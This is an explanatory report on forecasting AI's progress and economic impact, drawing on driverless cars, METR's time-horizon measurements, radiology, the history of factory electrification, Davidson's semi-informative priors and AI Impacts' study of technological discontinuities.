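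When a Waymo driverless car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote team for help. Karpathy suspected that such teams were more involved than passengers realise, though he said he knew nothing about Waymo's arrangements in particular. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles, or four for every hundred rides. The service would not be considered dependable if every such stop ended the journey. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the service grew without its cars becoming noticeably more independent. Sceptics who expect people to wait for AI agents that never need help may therefore be wrong.

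### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how AI agents' success rate changes with task length, defined as the time skilled people need to complete the task. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The model itself may take much more or less time than people do.

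For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's original set of tasks gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. So the same model could have an even chance at half a day's work and still fail at one in five tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Headlines tend to quote the first number, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the second, or a stricter one. METR's curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task in minutes:

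chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/289)^0.58)

Extending it to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This figure is doubtful, since a few faulty or ambiguous tasks would distort it, but it does show how far a 50% horizon is from the reliability Karpathy has in mind.

These two horizons also test the formula for independent errors. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 for earlier models, its chance of success would halve with each further 4 hours 49 minutes, and it would have an 80% chance at tasks of about 93 minutes. The measured figure is 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often, or succeeded at long ones more often, than the formula predicts. Perhaps some tasks suit the model and others don't, whatever their length. Repairing mistakes may also help it on longer tasks. But the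 measurements are rough. METR's 95% range for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range the formula would predict 35 minutes, which is close to the measured 27.

METR originally found that AI agents' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 23 months, close to the two years that an added nine of reliability took at Tesla. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about ten months for a tenfold increase. The comparison is loose because horizons can lengthen through new skills as well as fewer errors. Still, anyone who applies the pace of driverless cars to AI agents should explain why it fits systems whose measured progress has been faster.

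The same update, which included more long tasks, gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because very few of its present tasks are that long. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range of the data, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. The Mythos Preview figure mostly suggests that METR needs harder tasks.

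### Cars, code and the cost of a mistake

Driverless cars had to be very reliable before anyone could use them, because a mistake at 40 miles an hour can kill someone before there is time to correct it. California also requires permits to test and operate them, and it can withdraw permission, as Cruise and Waymo both found. But a company can start using a coding agent the same afternoon it decides to, run the code where it can do no harm, and throw it away if it doesn't work. An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore already be useful, provided checking its work takes less time than doing it.

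Patel raised several such differences with Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade had gone into teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic away. He thought language models already had much of this understanding, so moving an agent to a new kind of work might be more like taking an existing driverless car to a new city. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about cost, and thought that anything made of "bits" was vastly easier to change and spread than anything physical. He was less sure about the first point, because the models still made many mistakes and nobody knew how much of this understanding they already had.

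His reply about serious software deserves more weight than it usually gets. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake as rarely as a careful engineer does, say once in seven years' worth of work. An agent that writes code all day and night finishes that much work far sooner than a person would, and a company may run thousands of copies. Disastrous mistakes would then happen often, even though each piece of work is as safe as the engineer's.

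Code can also be harder to check than it seems. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, some real tasks from established software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the work was ready to use, because of problems such as poor documentation or missing tests. Later models are much better, so the 38% is out of date, but code that passes the tests may still not be fit for use.

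The analogy is therefore strongest for work in which mistakes are harmful, hard to notice and impossible to undo, such as running a hospital's drug orders without supervision. It is weak for work that a person or a program can check easily. This difference makes the analogy testable. If agents remain unreliable for years even at tasks that are easy to check thoroughly, the harm caused by failures was not the main obstacle, and driverless cars will have been a better guide than critics of the analogy think. If agents instead become dependable at checked work while people still have to watch them closely elsewhere, forecasting a single date for "dependable agents" will make little sense.

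### Hinton and the radiologists

In medicine, too, software did well in demonstrations long before it could take over a job. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

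Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than doctors, and he gave advice that assumed radiologists would lose their jobs as a result. The prediction and the advice turned out differently, but people often retell them as a single forecast that every radiologist would be out of work by 2021.

The software did well on particular tasks. In January 2020 a team at Google reported in *Nature* that its program had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. In a Swedish trial of some 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists working with software found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, with 44% less reading. But radiologists interpret many kinds of scan and look for hundreds of conditions, and no program of 2021 could do all of that. Programs also had trouble with images from unfamiliar hospitals. In 2018 John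 Zech and colleagues tested a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons it did significantly worse on images from hospitals it had not trained on.

Hinton's five-year forecast was right about some tasks and wrong about radiology as a whole. His ten-year forecast, which ended in November 2026, is harder to judge because a program that scores well on one kind of scan may not beat radiologists on the others, and he never said which tests would settle it.

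Hinton's advice was bad. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016 and used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Even excellent image-analysis software would have left radiologists with plenty to do. A 2013 study of hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest working with other doctors, patients and trainees, and performing procedures. If software had done all the interpretation and nothing else had changed, hospitals would still have needed nearly two-thirds as many radiologists. In fact, hospitals ordered more scans. American doctors usually need five years to train in radiology,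 so anyone who decided against it in 2016 on Hinton's advice would have missed the chance to qualify in about 2021, when hospitals were short of radiologists.

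## Electricity: how long a working technology takes to change the economy

The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech at Stanford University. Enthusiasts about AI's economic impact like the comparison because electricity changed almost every industry. People who expect that impact to come slowly like it too, because American factories used electric motors for more than thirty years before becoming much more productive. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because software could not yet do all of their work, but the history of electricity suggests that even a machine that works well can take decades to change an economy.

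### A new engine in an old factory

Economists in the 1980s could not explain why productivity was growing so slowly when firms were buying so many computers. The economic historian Paul David (1990) offered a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have remarked that dynamos, which generate electric current, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

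Thomas Edison began selling electric power from a central station in 1882. In 1899 electric lamps lit only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%.

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), describes the system that the motors replaced. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the long shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

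The first factory owners to adopt electric power usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, so the machines stayed in the same rows. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. Electric power was cleaner and steadier, and it saved small users money. A small steam engine burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could burn as little as 1.5, so a printer who needed five horsepower saved money by buying current from a central station. A big mill already had an efficient engine and gained little unless it could get cheap power from a distant waterfall.

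### A motor for each machine

In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. It could switch off any department that was not working, and it lost less power to friction because the shafts were shorter. Owners could also put machines that did related jobs in the same room.

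The largest change came when factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the single-storey factories that resulted. Materials moved through them faster and more reliably, the buildings were lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the rest.

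Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity went from driving a twentieth of factory machinery to driving more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, began to rise. This timing fits David's account, in which the main gains came from redesigning factories around electric motors.

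Labour was also scarcer in the 1920s. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States, but the war and then new laws cut off the flow. David and Wright estimate that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was also spreading. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but electricity and scarce labour both affected nearly every industry. We therefore can't tell from the 1920s how much electricity would have achieved without the other changes.

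### Why factory owners waited

Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity. The real price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914–17, as regional power companies with large stations replaced generators inside individual factories. But David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the continued use of old factories that still worked.

Suppose an owner has already paid for a steam-powered factory and can make a shirt there for $1.00. An electric factory could make it for $0.70, plus $0.40 a shirt to pay for the new building. The owner should keep the old factory, because switching would raise the total cost of a shirt to $1.10. A newcomer, who has to pay for a building either way, may well choose the electric design. If factories last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half of the old ones will still be running after twenty years.

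Because this explanation is specific, a forecaster who expects AI to take as long as electricity did has to say what corresponds to the old factory in AI's case. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his essay, David cautioned against taking his comparison between computers and dynamos very literally.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *A New Industrial Revolution* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power, another general-purpose technology, with better bread ovens, which help only bakers. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the usual definition, which has three parts. A general-purpose technology has great scope for continual improvement. It also has many different uses in many industries. The screw doesn't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses it, its only use is to fasten things together. Finally,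 the technology's benefits depend heavily on changes in other technologies, as those of the electric motor did on new machine tools and new factories.

Such technologies are slow to change the economy because they depend on other changes. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists who were then at Oxford, use this idea to predict how AI will affect military power. They think electricity is a better guide than a new weapon, which an army either has or lacks, although many writers on the subject treat AI like one. Electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces, in uses as different as radio, searchlights and submarine engines. It also helped them indirectly by making the factories that supplied them more productive.

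Ding and Dafoe use Russia to show that having a device early is not enough. In 1904 Russian forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its production of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. As a result, its forces could not exploit the technology as fully as Britain's did. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that AI will quickly let weaker countries overtake the United States.

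Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not establish how long it will take to spread. By definition, other things must change before the benefits of such a technology arrive, but that might take five years or fifty. The category is also loose. David and Wright complain that economists have put so many inventions into it, including lasers and the internet, that history may not have been long enough for that many revolutions.

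### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that scaling alone would not lead to AGI, made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it has much effect:

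| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | A code editor with AI built in |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit | Software tailored to each user |

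The examples come from slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Each stage has its own sources of delay. A product can fail even when the method behind it looks good. Epic, a medical software company, made a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps to find sepsis in old records but is useless for warning a doctor who has not yet noticed it.

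Widespread adoption can also involve little actual use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They summarise this as "deployment is not diffusion". A capability can reach people quickly, but they still have to learn what it is good for and change how they work.

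### What electricity can't show about capability

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in political forecasting comes from chance, and that skilled teams with simple tools are already close to the best anyone can do.

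Electrification does not support these predictions. Motors of several hundred horsepower were driving textile mills in the 1890s, long before most factories had electric drive, so a technology can be highly capable while few people use it. Slow adoption of AI is therefore not a sign that its abilities are near a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them warmed to the idea of AI as a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that these people had misunderstood it. Their forecast of slow change is meant to hold even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

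The predictions about forecasting and persuasion need other evidence. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon far surpass people. He objected that there is no reason evolution would have given people the best possible ability to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

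This reply answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it makes their prediction harder to test. If people may use the most advanced AI, they can hardly lose to it, because they can always copy its forecast. The original prediction was bolder because it limited people to "simple automated tools". A contest over hundreds of questions between AI systems and trained teams using only such tools could prove it wrong.

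### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

Electricity suppliers had to build power stations and run wires to every customer, whereas a company can use an AI model over the internet, on computers it already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, and think this has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".

Narayanan and Kapoor may be underestimating the difference between electrification and AI. If factories electrified slowly mainly because owners did not want to replace buildings that still worked, much of the delay has no direct counterpart in AI, since a firm can try a language model without replacing its buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to obstacles such as regulation, old procedures and unwritten knowledge. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.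 These obstacles are real, but they vary widely between industries, and there is no particular reason to expect that removing them will take as long as a brick factory takes to wear out.

AI might also help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not plan a new factory or teach anyone to run it. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions. If AI became reliable enough to do a whole job, a firm might be able to use it much like a new employee, with little reorganisation. Greater capability would then remove some of the barriers to adoption, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as John Deere, a maker of farm machinery, so people were doing much of this work. If customers need less of that help as models improve, that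 would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor.

The most important difference is that AI could do research to improve itself, which electricity could not. In *AI 2027*, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do the next round of research faster. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, observes that the decisive progress in this scenario happens inside a laboratory, in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers learn from what happens when people use their products, so slow adoption also slows invention.

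Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better-designed AI would still face external limits. It could not make a clinical trial finish before patients respond to the drug, or make a parliament change the law. This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, but a less convincing one that the transformation will take decades, because an AI that was much better at research might also find ways to need fewer trials or to design products that fit existing laws. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

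*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, and it limits what anyone can learn from the early years, because people who expect AI to spread like electricity and people who expect it to speed up sharply later could both predict modest effects today.

### What the figures for 2026 show

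The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Both figures come from the same version of the question. An earlier version asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and fewer firms said yes to it, so comparing answers across the two versions would exaggerate the growth.

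At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about ten years to go from 25% to 53% of factory power. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot a question or the whole business depends on AI, while the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that motors supplied. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a closer match, and it was tiny in 2024.

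McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed managers about their own firms for *The state of AI in 2026*. It reported that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This looks like the early decades of factory electrification, when use grew much faster than the benefits.

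There are other explanations, however. The question covers only whether there was any effect, not its size, so the effects could have grown at the firms that already had one. Competition may also pass the gains on to customers. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 10% and lowers its prices to match, the industry has become more productive but no firm's earnings have improved. And managers may not know how much AI has contributed.

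Software provides more direct evidence, because researchers can measure several stages of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding activity, each release took more than twice as much of it as before.

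A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as ever. The time per release falls to:

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

A team could then release about 30% more programs in the same time. The remaining work might be testing, design or deciding what to build. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result. Some of the extra activity could also be code that nobody needed, so it may not mean faster work. But the calculation shows why speeding up one step has limited value until people change the others, much as a better engine helped little in a factory that kept its shafts.

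Sales figures are much more dramatic. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, quoted by Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. In August Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and the latest are the least certain. If the latest figures are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue was around 0.1% of world output.

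The number of users has grown quickly too, though again the companies supply the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that ChatGPT's first 100 million users, gained in about two months, mostly reflected curiosity, because a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. But growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people were using it every week. Early curiosity is unlikely to explain that many users, although the figure doesn't show how much they used it or for what.

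Rapidly growing sales are strong evidence that buyers expect AI to be useful, but the economy can still change slowly while sales grow. Between 1899 and 1919 the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew 33-fold, while output per hour rose by 28%. A large rise in output per hour across many industries within the next few years, before most firms had reorganised their work, would be much better evidence than sales growth that AI is changing the economy faster than electricity did.

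## Turning past technologies into a probability

Electricity is a single case, so it can't give a base rate. A forecaster who wants one has to choose a reference class, which is easier for some projects than for others.

In 1993 Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a team in Israel, which had included Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

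The members' first method relied on the details of their own project. Kahneman and Lovallo called this the inside view. The outside view looks at what happened to similar projects, and is also called reference-class forecasting (*Inside vs. outside view*, Effective Altruism Forum entry). The forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for anything that makes the new case easier or harder than the others.

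The curriculum team could easily choose a reference class because other teams had done almost the same job, but human-level AI has no such obvious class.

### Davidson's four classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, uses several reference classes instead of one. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that they haven't built AGI. He then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will exist by 2036. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

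His method starts from the chance that the very first year of work would succeed, which he calls the first-trial probability. He looked for limits on this number, *f*, in four classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | What it suggests for *f* | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
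| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high *f* would predict an unrealistic number of breakthroughs each decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed unsolved | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson judged from the 11 successes that a serious field should have about a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, and then calculated the value of *f* that gives this result, 1/300. The list leaves out unfinished projects such as fusion power. He tried to correct for this selection effect in his cautious figure, but the size of the correction was also his own judgement.

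The second class guards against a method that gives high probabilities to too many technologies. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of his work, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If the method gave each of a dozen such technologies a good chance of arriving within ten years, we would have reason to distrust its estimate for AGI.

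Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### From the first year to the next ten

The calculation goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of *N* days so far. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

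Davidson's model works the same way, but with a different imaginary record. It assumes that every year of research has the same unknown chance of success. If *f* is 1/300, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success in 300 imaginary years. After *n* real years of failure, the record contains one success in 1/*f* + *n* years, so next year's chance of success is:

1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

The chance that next year fails is therefore (1/*f* + *n* − 1) / (1/*f* + *n*). If it does fail, the chance that the year after also fails is (1/*f* + *n*) / (1/*f* + *n* + 1). To find the chance that *m* years in a row all fail, we multiply *m* fractions like these. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (1/*f* − 1 + *n*) / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success within *m* years:

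*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Suppose that all 70 years from 1957 to 2026 count as failures. The formula then gives these results for the ten years to 2036:

| First-year chance, *f* | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12.3% |

These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast, because the calculation leaves out everything we know about present AI systems and would give the same result however capable they were.

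Laplace's rule is a poor choice for AI. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing *f*, the chance of success in the first period, to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance within a century. Switching from years to months then requires a smaller *f*, and the forecast barely changes.

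Under this formula, decades of failure reduce a high starting estimate by a much larger proportion than a low one. With *f* at 1/2, 70 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 50% to 1.4%. With *f* at 1/300, they cut it only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised that it didn't arrive in 70 years. So the record is strong evidence against the optimism of the 1950s but adds little to a sceptic's case. Davidson found that an estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

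The method also has an upper limit. Even if *f* were 1, meaning certain success in the first year, the formula would give 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years. No choice of class can raise this version's estimate to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. A forecaster who was very sure of the difficulty from the start could get past the limit by beginning with more imaginary successes, so that failures count for less. With *f* at 1/100, 50 failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/150 if there is one imaginary success, but only to 1/105 if there are ten. Davidson thinks nobody knew enough about AGI in advance to justify ten.

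The probability also depends on when one starts counting failures. At the end of 2020, Davidson counted 64 years of failure and, with *f* = 1/300, calculated a 4.2% chance of success in the next 16 years. If serious attempts began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the figure is 4.8%. If people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, as someone could argue, it falls to 0.22%. But ancient inventors made very little progress each year, and when Davidson weighted years by how much technology or the economy advanced, the early start gave about 3%.

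### Counting growth instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried a version in which each trial is a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far.

He compared AI with American research as a whole, where the number of researchers had grown by about 4.3% a year. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, and growth of 11% contains about 2.5 times as many steps of 1%. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as 2.5 ordinary years. In the example above, the 70 failed years become about 174 and the next ten become about 25:

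| First-year chance, *f* | Counting calendar years | Counting growth in research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 12.4% |

The sceptic's forecast nearly doubles, while the optimist's hardly changes. Faster growth means more attempts in the next ten years but also more failures so far, and those failures lower the forecast most for someone who expected quick success.

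Davidson's third version counts each 1% increase in the computation that developers use to train their largest system. This can raise the forecast because spending on computation had sped up, so a disproportionate share of the growth would fall in the near future. By his figures, the computation used to train the largest system grew by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020. He expected it to grow by 3.3 more by 2036 if developers then spent $100 million on a single training run, and by 6.3 more if they spent $100 billion. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% at the lower spending level and 13% at the higher one, compared with 4.2% when he counted years.

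Davidson called $100 million a conservative assumption, and he was right, since Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. The computing version also needs a way to convert research into computation. Davidson assumed that doubling all AI research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He based this on a study of image recognition, in which better methods had cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold over seven years, roughly the time in which AI research doubled. A single task is weak evidence for a rate meant to apply to all of AI.

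His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation. The computation version also draws on estimates of the brain's computation. He gave each version a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The combined result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other weights and inputs that he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18% by 2036.

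Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the chances of ten necessary steps to get their much lower figure of 0.4% by 2043. Davidson also tried dividing AGI into separate requirements, but this raised his forecast, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two independent requirements. He had kept the chance of success within the first century fixed, so making early success less likely moved some of the probability to later years. He also assumed nothing about how many requirements researchers had already met. Dividing a project into steps therefore doesn't by itself lower a forecast, but it does when the forecaster also claims to know that many difficult steps remain.

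A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the model, called the model useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. There is indeed no clear first attempt at AGI, but Davidson answers that the model can be treated as a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, without any trials. This makes *f* easier to understand, since *f* = 1/300 then means a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of starting, but *f* is still just as hard to estimate.

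### How often technology jumps ahead

Forecasters who extend a trend can go badly wrong if progress suddenly leaps ahead of it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in the history of technology. The researchers collected suspected examples from their own knowledge, online searches and the public. For each case, they looked for a measure of progress, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered historical data on it. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example.

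AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

In 38 trends the group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were at least a hundred years. Many of these came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that clearly departed from an established trend by more than a century:

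| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
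| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon or passenger across the Atlantic | 351 for a weapon |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |

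The Eiffel Tower measured even higher, at around 10,000 years, but it isn't among the ten.

On average, each trend had about one of these large, clear jumps per thousand years. That would suggest a chance of about 1% in any given decade, but we can't treat it as a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for selecting cases and that the set is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, since the researchers were looking for them. It therefore offers its results only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

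The size of a jump also depends on what we measure and how we expect the earlier trend to continue. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power for their weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if we assume ships grew at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we account for naval ships having grown faster than exponentially.

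Some jumps came from gradual improvement. Aeroplanes gained speed and range each year, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. By then they were much faster than ships, so the record jumped. Someone who had followed aeroplanes closely could have predicted this. An AI agent might likewise improve smoothly for years and then suddenly become useful for a job once it made few enough mistakes to work alone.

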